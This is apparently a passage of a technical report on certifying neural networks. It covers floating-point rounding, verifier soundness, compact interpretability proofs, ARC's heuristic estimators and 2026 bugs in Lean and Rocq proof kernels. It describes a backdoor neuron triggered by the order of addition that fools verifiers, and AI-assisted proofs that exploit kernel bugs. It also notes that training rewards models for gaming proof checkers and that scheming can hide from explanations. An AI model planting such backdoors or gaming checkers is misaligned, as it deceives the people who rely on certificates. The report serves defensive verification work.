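*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, describes a more general attack. They added a neuron like d to a classifier of handwritten digits and wired it so that certain results from the neuron make the network give wrong answers. The machine's arithmetic triggers this backdoor, so it affects either every picture or none. The network normally classifies 98.11% of test pictures correctly, but only 0.11% when the backdoor is active.

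They tested one of these networks with two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs):

| | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture at a time | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Ten pictures at a time | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In three of the four columns, accuracy depends on how many pictures the program processes at once, a setting an engineer might change just to save time.

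The researchers then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on their networks, using the first 100 test pictures. A configuration passed only if it certified none of the pictures. All ten passed on the network in the table. Six failed on a second network that responds to a different order of addition, and all ten failed on a third. All ten also failed on a network whose backdoor activates at a precision the verifier does not use.

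Several of these verifiers already guard against rounding. The usual method is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. It need not contain the result that another machine computes. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example:

| Order | Result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2^24 + 1) + 1 | 2^24 | 2^24 to 2^24 + 4 |
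| (1 + 1) + 2^24 | 2^24 + 2 | 2^24 + 2 only |

A verifier that uses the second order never has to round, so its interval contains a single number. A machine that uses the first order gets a number outside that interval.

None of the eight setups activated the backdoor in the third network, because very few orders of addition do. The researchers argue that verifiers should find it anyway, since listing every order a complex system might use is very hard. Their argument is reasonable when the certifier does not know where the network will run. If the hardware and software are fixed, the certifier only needs a proof for the order they use.

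### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, better shows the risk when nobody has planted a backdoor. He studied a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the winning score leads every other score by more than L × ε, no input change of size ε can alter the answer. L is usually an overestimate, which adds a safety margin that may absorb rounding error.

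Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, even though the certifier had a formal proof of correctness and calculated with exact fractions. The false certificates involved changes to the input of between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, which are far too small to matter. At the sizes of change that people normally certify, up to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test picture.

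He then added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer of the digit classifier, and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases some of the small differences between pictures. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

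So rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof that leaves a reasonable margin if the network comes from a trusted developer. The certifier should not assume this about a stranger's network, because a network can have normal accuracy on test pictures even when rounding invalidates its proof.

### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

Rounding also affects refutations, because an input that violates a property on one machine may satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues first noticed this in the 2025 competition, when they replayed counterexamples on different hardware, and it led them to add the second scoring rule, with its tolerance of a millionth. That rule changed the scores as well as the error counts:

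| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, tolerance of a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 |

Under the second rule, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as errors, so NNV and nnenum swapped places even though no tool's answers had changed.

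Ladner and colleagues point out that such a rule could count two contradictory answers as right. For 2026, when near misses no longer overturned proofs, they ran every counterexample with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor and required the input to lie exactly inside the permitted set. A tool still got its points for a counterexample if the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001. They acknowledge that these rules make the scoring repeatable but don't settle how a borderline network will behave elsewhere.

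A certifier has an easier task than the organisers, because only one system matters. It makes sense to replay every counterexample on that system. If the gap between the proved limit and the required one is smaller than the possible rounding error, the certifier should treat the property as unproved.

### Remedies and their costs

**Exact arithmetic in the checker** prevents the checker's own rounding errors, but the certifier that Murray fooled already used it. It can also be very slow. For one classifier, it took tens of hours to calculate with exact fractions how much the first layer can stretch its input. Murray did the calculation for the whole network in 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit numbers and tracking the largest possible error. The two methods' results agreed to about ten significant digits on the three image classifiers.

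**Fixing the order of operations** makes outward rounding work for the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves this for sums, if the verifier uses the same order and precision as the network. The certifier then has to fix the hardware, the software versions and the number of inputs processed at once, and the program may run more slowly without parallel calculation. The slowdown matters little for a small controller, since a single processor can run an ACAS Xu network in a fixed order in well under a millisecond.

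Without a fixed order of addition, a verifier could try to find the order that gives the most extreme result. The researchers suspect that this is NP-hard, and they show that obvious guesses fail. For example, adding the largest number first does not always give the lowest total, even though it makes small terms more likely to vanish. For 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2^24 + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2^24 + 4. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) reports two new verifiers that can handle any order, though in February 2026 the work on them was still being prepared for publication.

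**Adding an allowance for rounding** is less precise, but it does not require knowing the worst order. Murray's method certifies a picture only if the winning score's lead is greater than L × ε + E, where E limits the combined effect of rounding on the original picture and on every altered version. It rejected all the false certificates described above. The table compares its certified accuracy on 32-bit networks with that of ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding. ERAN's figures cover a somewhat smaller set of changes.

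| Pictures | Murray, ignoring rounding | Murray, with allowance | ERAN, ignoring rounding | ERAN, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 0.02% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 0.02% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0% |

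These results for Murray's method use an extra 64-bit run of the network to measure the actual rounding error on each picture. Without that run, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 17.0%. The 62-class network has the same design as the CIFAR-10 one but loses much less certified accuracy, so network size does not explain the difference. CIFAR-10 pictures have more and larger input values relative to the change being certified, so the allowance for rounding error is relatively larger.

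The method loses no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It covers only fully connected networks with ReLU or similarly simple activation functions. It also assumes that the hardware rounds each operation separately, but some fast graphics routines merge operations. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

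**Verifying the program's source code** would automatically account for rounding and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network C code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases and the wrong answer in 3%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. One difficulty is that C does not specify the exact results of functions such as tanh, but supplying explicit code for these functions helped very little. Even a correct proof about the source code may not hold for the compiled program, because some settings let the compiler reorder additions.

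**Using whole numbers** keeps the order of addition from affecting the result, because integer addition is exact as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Jia and Rinard recommend networks of this kind, but these usually still round when they rescale values between layers, so the proof has to include the exact rounding rule. The main drawback is that accuracy often falls when developers convert a network to low precision. Rounding only the inputs, as in the ACAS Xu enumeration, does not make the arithmetic inside the network exact.

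### Other differences between the proof and the system

Even with perfect arithmetic, the verifier may have checked the wrong network. Developers usually build a network in PyTorch and export it to ONNX, a common file format that most verifiers read. George and colleagues describe several ways the export can change the network. Some export tools record only the operations in one sample run, so they miss any branch the run did not take. The meaning of an operation can depend on the version of the format. The exported network may also handle the edges of an image differently or arrange its inputs in a different order. Some layers behave differently in training than in use, so exporting a network in training mode changes what it computes. TorchLean avoids some of these problems by running and checking the same graph.

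The file that specifies the property can cause similar trouble. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original format had no precise grammar, so each tool interpreted it slightly differently. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

Preprocessing can make a correct proof useless. Many image classifiers subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a typical spread before the first layer. Suppose colours run from 0 to 1 and the spread is 0.25. A change of two levels out of 255 is about 0.0078 before preprocessing and 0.031 after it. If someone enters 0.0078 as the allowed change to the preprocessed values, the proof covers changes of only half a level. Digital pictures change in whole levels, so the certificate would cover only the original picture.

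The input set also has to match what the sensors can report. Suppose x1 in the toy network is an angle in degrees divided by 180. If the deployed program leaves out the division, an angle of 90 degrees enters the network as 90, and with x2 = 0 the output is 180. The proof does not apply here, because it covers only inputs between −1 and 1. A range check would catch this mistake, but only if it examines the numbers that enter the network. It would not catch a faulty sensor that reports a plausible but wrong angle.

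The certifier can catch many of these errors by running the original network, the exported file and the deployed system on the same raw inputs and comparing the outputs. Matching outputs do not prove that all three compute the same function, as the spike in the toy network showed, but a missing division or the wrong treatment of picture edges will usually cause a mismatch within a few inputs.

### What the certificate should record

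An outsider needs enough information to confirm that the certificate describes the system they are examining. The easiest way to check a file is with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. The table lists what to record, with entries for a system that runs the original toy network.

| What to record | Entry for the toy network |
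|---|---|
| Hashes of the deployed weights, the exported network and the property file | Three codes |
| Export program and its version | None; the verifier read the deployed file |
| Input set in the sensor's units, with all preprocessing | Two readings from −1 to 1, no preprocessing |
| Response to inputs outside the set | Switch to the fallback controller |
| Output set | y ≤ 2.5 |
| Number format and rounding rule | 32-bit, round to nearest |
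| Order of addition | Irrelevant, because each sum has only two nonzero terms |
| Proved limit, including rounding | 2.0000003 |
| Processor, software versions, compiler settings and number of inputs per run | Exact names and values |
| Checker, its version and its settings | Exact fractions, no steps skipped |
| Assumptions without a proof | The processor follows the floating-point standard |
| Sample inputs and exact outputs | (0.5, 0.75) gives 1.25 |

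For a larger network, the sample outputs should include every digit. If the deployed system's last digits differ, it is probably using a different precision or order of addition, and the certifier should find out why, even if the difference looks harmless.

The list of unproved assumptions is easy to leave out, but *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) includes a good one. It states that its calculations use 64-bit numbers without outward rounding, except for a listed group of certificates that its authors checked again. The second check still relies on an error limit for five library functions, which they measured but did not prove. Readers can therefore tell which certificates had the second check and that replacing the function library would require new measurements.

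## Proving average accuracy with short proofs

To show how often a network is right overall, which a certificate for a box of inputs does not do, a certifier chooses a probability distribution over inputs and proves that the network's average accuracy on it is at least some number b. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, as it did for the rounded ACAS Xu inputs, but the computation grows with the number of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for a method that needs less computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out, and a compact proof uses that understanding to avoid most of the enumeration.

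### A network that picks the largest number

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, all equally likely, and each transformer saw less than 2.5% of them in training. Each has one layer with one attention head, the part that decides how much weight each number in the sequence gets. Their average accuracy on all inputs was 99.92%.

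They then worked out how the networks do it. In the one they examined most closely, a number's attention score rises by about 1.22 each time the number increases by one, and its share of attention is proportional to e raised to that score. So 52 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 51, and over two million times as much as 40. The attention head then copies whatever it attends to, which is usually the largest number. Copying is unreliable for the numbers 0 to 5, but fewer than one sequence in 10,000 has a maximum that small. The order of the numbers has a slight effect, and so does a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head.

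A compact proof has two parts. One is a theorem that a certain program, given any weights for this kind of network, never outputs a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The other is a record of running that program on the actual weights. An explanation of how the network works only guides the design of the program. If the explanation is wrong, the bound will be low but still valid.

### Where each shortcut loses tightness

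The attention head computes a weighted average of what the four numbers in the input contribute, and an average is most extreme when the contributions are alike. Gross and colleagues use this to show that the network is right on an input such as 17, 52, 8, 40 if it is right on simpler sequences, such as 17, 52, 17, 40 and 8, 52, 8, 40. The program therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose those three. For each choice, the program considers different numbers of copies and assumes the least favourable order. It counts an input as wrong unless all the simpler versions pass, so it rejects some inputs that the network gets right. On average, this proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

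A faster program can't check every set of three, so it groups all numbers that are at least a given distance below the maximum and assumes the worst about the group. It combines the most attention any member attracts with the strongest push any member gives towards a wrong answer, even if these come from different numbers.

The weights determine how far below the maximum the group must start. In the closely examined network, full attention to the maximum usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. A smaller number could raise a wrong answer by about 43 points if it got as much attention as the maximum. A number one step below the maximum gets 1/3.4 as much attention, so it can raise a wrong answer by about 13 points, enough to overturn the lead. A number three steps below can add only about 1.1 points, so even three of them could not overturn it. The program does not certify sequences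 whose second-largest number is too close to the maximum, which excludes about 6.9% of all inputs.

It also loosens the bound by adding worst cases that cannot occur together, as interval arithmetic did on the toy network. A partial fix is to separate out the average part of an effect, combine that part exactly with the other effects, and take the worst case only of what remains. This raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

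The last shortcut simplifies the attention scores, which form a 64 × 64 table with one score for each pairing of a last number with another number. Nearly all of the table follows one pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the other number, whatever the last number is. Across the 151 networks, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The program can compute the pattern exactly and bound the rest. It can treat the direct path in much the same way.

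| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Simplify attention with the cheapest error limit, direct path in full | 2^21 | 31.6% |

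The methods in the last three rows save almost no computation overall, because the program still has to compute the full table that describes copying, and the researchers found no way to shorten that part. These rows measure how much looser the bound would be if the program used less computation for the other parts.

In all, they tried 102 proof strategies: the first two in the table and 100 variants of the others. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter when a network's attention table was closer to a single pattern. So a more accurate explanation seems to give a better proof, although even in the clearest case, the closeness of the match accounted for only 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

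The method saves more computation as the input gets longer. Networks that find the largest of 20 numbers have about 10^36 possible inputs, and running them all would take roughly 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The three-number method proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

A certifier could not adopt these results without further work. The theorems concern exact arithmetic, but the programs and networks ran in floating point, and Gross and colleagues leave that gap to later work. They also give only sketches of some proofs for the faster methods.

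Random testing is also a strong competitor. If a network answers 10,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly, its error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, and nobody has to understand how the network works. A proof gives a bound that is certain. It also shows which groups of inputs are safe, so a certifier can recalculate the bound if some inputs turn out to be more common in use. But a bound of 95.3% leaves 4.7% of inputs unproved, and these could include a rare, serious failure. Compact proofs would clearly improve on testing only if their bounds came very close to 100%.

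### Small errors whose worst cases add up

The attention table is the product of four matrices, and after removing the main patterns from each, what remains looks like noise. In the closely examined network, this noise changes the comparison between two numbers by at most 1.85. For scale, one step up in size changes the same quantity by about 6.9 (the earlier figure of 1.22 is this number divided by √32). The noise is therefore harmless, but finding that out directly means multiplying the matrices, which is the work the proof is meant to avoid. The cheaper methods assume that the errors in each matrix line up in the worst possible way:

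| How to limit the noise | Limit | Equivalent steps in size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them in two groups, then assume the worst | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at every matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 396 |

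The input numbers differ by at most 63 steps, so under the limit of 97 the noise could make the network rank 0 above 63. Replacing the limit of 5.67 with 97 reduces this network's proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%, although the network has not changed.

Gross and colleagues call this problem *compounding structureless noise* and consider it the main obstacle to compact proofs. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up. If so, studying those networks for longer would not help. Their transformers have a single layer, and errors could compound further with each additional layer.

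### Other tasks and larger models

The transformers that find a maximum have no ReLUs, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that has them. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but they established what the ReLU layer does by running it on every pair of inputs.

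Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The result is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the weights determine the rectangle's position and width. Because the curve is never steeper than 2, the widths limit the total error, and a program can compute that limit without trying every pair. The standard for success was modest, however: an error smaller than the integral itself. The result also concerns one layer's output, so it is not yet a bound on accuracy.

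In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended compact proofs to group operations, such as clock arithmetic and shuffling objects. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

In all of these projects, people had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the values in every layer of the original as a mixture of a few features. The proof follows the crosscoder's error through the layers:

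error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most the layer can magnify a difference. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, this produced a useful bound within a single layer, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous, meaning too weak to rule anything out.

Much of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron, but the proof tracks only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder's description. That should tighten future proofs, but it does nothing about the repeated multiplication by K.

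Errors can multiply in the same way in *BlockCert*'s bound for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. If each of the 20 blocks after an error could double it, the error would grow about a millionfold. A bound that stays small therefore has to assume that the blocks don't magnify differences, which nobody can currently prove for a real model over all inputs. *BlockCert* also measures each block's error on a set of prompts, so its bound is not guaranteed to hold for every input.

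A proof of this kind also needs an explanation that matches the network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses neural network verifiers to check this for the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It proves upper bounds on the mismatch at individual layers, for sets of inputs around particular sentences. The match gets worse in later layers. Attacks found actual mismatches that grew in the same way, so this is not just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one of the simplified networks reduced the proved bound by about 90%.

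Ladner and Althoff build the input set for each layer separately, so these results do not combine into a statement about the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, relies on α,β-CROWN and so has the same limits on size. None of this work has produced a useful accuracy bound for a complete language model.

### What to do when no short proof exists

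One response is to keep requiring proofs and treat a weak bound as a sign that the explanation is incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they reward explanations for being both accurate and simple. Gross and colleagues likewise argue that the difficulties in their proofs are difficulties in understanding networks. Requiring proofs helps a certifier because a sound proof cannot overstate accuracy. But if noise has no short explanation, this approach may never certify a large network, however well the network performs.

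The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund the work of Gross and colleagues, is pursuing a different standard. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. They want a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. New arguments can move the guess in either direction, but they cannot overturn a correct proof.

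In the toy network, for example, if x1 and x2 are equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, then x1 + x2 exceeds 1 for one-eighth of inputs, and so does x1 − x2. If the estimator presumes that these events are independent, it will estimate that both happen for 1/64 of inputs, which would put y above 2. The earlier proof by cases showed that y never exceeds 2, so once the estimator is given that proof, it should lower its estimate to zero.

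Here the presumption of independence overstated the risk, but it can also understate it. If two safeguards each fail on one input in a thousand, we would estimate under independence that both fail on one in a million, but the true rate is one in a thousand if they fail on the same inputs.

The noise in the attention table lets us test the presumption of no structure on a trained network. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover entries with random numbers of similar size, the largest effect on a comparison was typically about 1.31. The true figure was 1.85, and the best short proof gave 5.67. The presumption therefore came much closer than the proof, but a certifier who relied on it would have underestimated the noise by about 30%. The leftover entries do have some structure, since the errors tend to be larger for larger numbers.

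The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects such estimates to be correctable because of a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* adopts this idea. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be some explanation. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, stresses that the reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians can explain this heuristically, but in 2025 their only proof still depended on unproved conjectures. For networks, the principle would mean that any large error in an estimate points to some structure that a further argument could describe, although people might not find that argument in time.

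The best evidence so far comes from networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They compute the averages and spreads of each layer's values from those of the previous layer, with corrections for departures from a bell curve. On the toy network, treating the inputs to the two ReLUs as bell curves gives an average y of 0.651, compared with the true average of 0.667.

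For random networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions had 10 to 100 times less squared error than random sampling with the same amount of computation. They did especially well on rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error below 30%. That many random samples would almost always include no such event. With eight hidden layers, though, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

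This method guarantees accuracy only on average over random weights, so it does not bound the error for any particular network. Trained weights are also far from random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to address this by recording structure as it forms during training and passing it to the estimator as advice. Its post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why examining the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If weights can hide an algorithm in the same way, only the training process would reveal it. According to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it as advice.

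Choosing the arguments is another problem, because someone could supply arguments that are all true but all push the estimate in one direction. Christiano and colleagues leave open how to accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes, as a partial test, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects the next argument to raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. Even an honest search for arguments could miss what matters most. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of why a model performs well need not cover scheming, in which a model hides harmful aims, because scheming contributes nothing to that performance. In a later comment there, an ARC researcher writes that the group had much clearer answers to most such questions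 in 2026 than in 2025.

Both approaches also need a precise description of the inputs. That was easy for four numbers between 0 and 63, but nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people will ask a chatbot. ARC would estimate it from real examples, reasoning that training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the world's questions for that purpose. A proof based on such an estimate would hold for the estimated distribution, so the certifier would have to list as an unproved assumption that the estimate matches real use. The certifier should also list every presumption of independence behind a heuristic estimate. For now, heuristic estimates are more useful for deciding where to test than as part of a certificate.

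## Deciding whether to trust the checker

A certificate lets us trust the checker instead of the verifier, but the checker is also a program, and its bugs could let a false proof through. The Imandra checker for Marabou's proofs depends on Imandra, and TorchLean depends on Lean. People who build proof assistants have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly by keeping the part that accepts proofs very small. In 2026 AI models created new challenges for this approach by writing proofs too long for anyone to read and becoming good at finding bugs in proof checkers.

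### How a small kernel checks a large proof

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 5 is an expression of the type "whole number". The kernel computes the expression's type and compares it with the statement. The rest of the software helps a person or an AI model write the expression. It includes tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or fill in routine steps.

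In the part of the square where both of the toy network's ReLUs pass their inputs on, y = 2x1. A Lean user can rule out y ≥ 2.5 there by calling linarith, a tactic that searches for Farkas multipliers. It finds 1, 1 and 2, as in the earlier table, and writes out the addition in elementary steps that end in a contradiction. The kernel checks only those steps. If a bug in the search produced the wrong multipliers, the steps would not reach a contradiction and the kernel would reject them.

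Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, has the same design. According to a reply in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, tactics are outside the trusted base, so their bugs are harmless unless they corrupt the program's memory. HOL Light, an older system with a kernel of about 400 lines, does not store proofs. It relies on its programming language to let only the kernel's functions create an object of type "theorem". Lean and Rocq keep the whole proof, which takes up more space but lets someone else recheck it later with a different program.

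### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known test of this design came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

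The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The statement describes four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already examined it closely.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches Alpöge's theorem.
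4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers by different authors in different programming languages.

The fourth check used an exported file that contains only data. Lean files, by contrast, can run code while they compile, so a dishonest author could include a program that interferes with the kernel.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. An independent checker, nanoda, accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. Those results are five theorems covering the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it.

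On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it in five hours, and all six accepted it. More people can run more checkers on a shorter proof, though it is no more valid than a long one that passes the same checks. Length is an obstacle for external checkers. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the current approach does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

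The checkers confirmed the theorem well before mathematicians had worked out why it is true. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Most AI-written proofs get far less attention. The four checks come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted eight days before Alpöge's release. The post discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had published in October, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Nobody had yet run the recommended tests on these papers systematically. A certifier who receives an AI-written proof about a network should therefore expect to run the tests or pay someone else to run them.

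### The kernel bugs of 2026

Small kernels still have bugs. In 2026, researchers found seven in Rocq with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and several more were found in Lean.

Lean's developers fixed the first of these on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in more direct ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for proofs from untrusted authors. Comparator checks the proof separately and compares its statement with a trusted copy.

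The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check on one kind of nested data type. He describes it as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

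This bug could still be exploited after export, so comparator alone did not protect its users. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that nanoda did not have the bug. Yet Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting a second, unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had only just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these data types is a translation of the official code.

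More fixes followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped find many of the other mistakes, and nanoda caught all of those.

Neither July bug was likely to affect an honest proof. To exploit the Collatz bug, someone had to send a malformed definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary input checks would have rejected it. Some users suggested restricting the feature that makes this possible. De Moura disagrees, because an attacker can still bypass those checks by writing proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

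There is also little sign that AI models cheat in this way unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has seen no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to, and in *Riemann con leche* (2026) he describes the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. But training a model to get proofs accepted rewards it for finding such bugs, so a certifier should plan for dishonest proofs even if they have been rare so far.

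### What the Lean Kernel Arena tests

Breitner and others responded to the bugs by encouraging people to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and compares them, listed 36 in late November, written in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and even the typesetting language TeX. Each checker should reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones. Either answer is acceptable for another 30 files, which are corner cases. A checker may also decline a test.

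The ranking orders checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accepted, then by how many valid proofs they rejected, then by speed. This is the right order for a certifier, since accepting an invalid proof can certify something false, while rejecting a valid one wastes time. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted no invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six each. The official kernel judged all 247 proofs correctly, while nanoda made no mistakes but declined two valid proofs.

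Lean4lean also rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but it wrongly rejected seven valid ones, including a large file on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. So when checkers disagree, the proof may still be valid, and someone has to find the step on which they disagree and work out which checker is wrong.

A perfect score is limited evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs. If the 97 invalid proofs were a random sample of all the invalid proofs a checker might receive, rejecting every one would put its failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. But the sample isn't random, because people wrote many of the proofs to test particular rules or reproduce known bugs. The official kernel rejects them all partly because its developers have already fixed those bugs.

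### What a second checker adds

Suppose a false proof gets past one checker with probability p and past another with probability q. If the checkers fail independently, it gets past both with probability pq. But they may fail on the same inputs, as with the two safeguards discussed earlier.

Without independence, the probability is

p × r,

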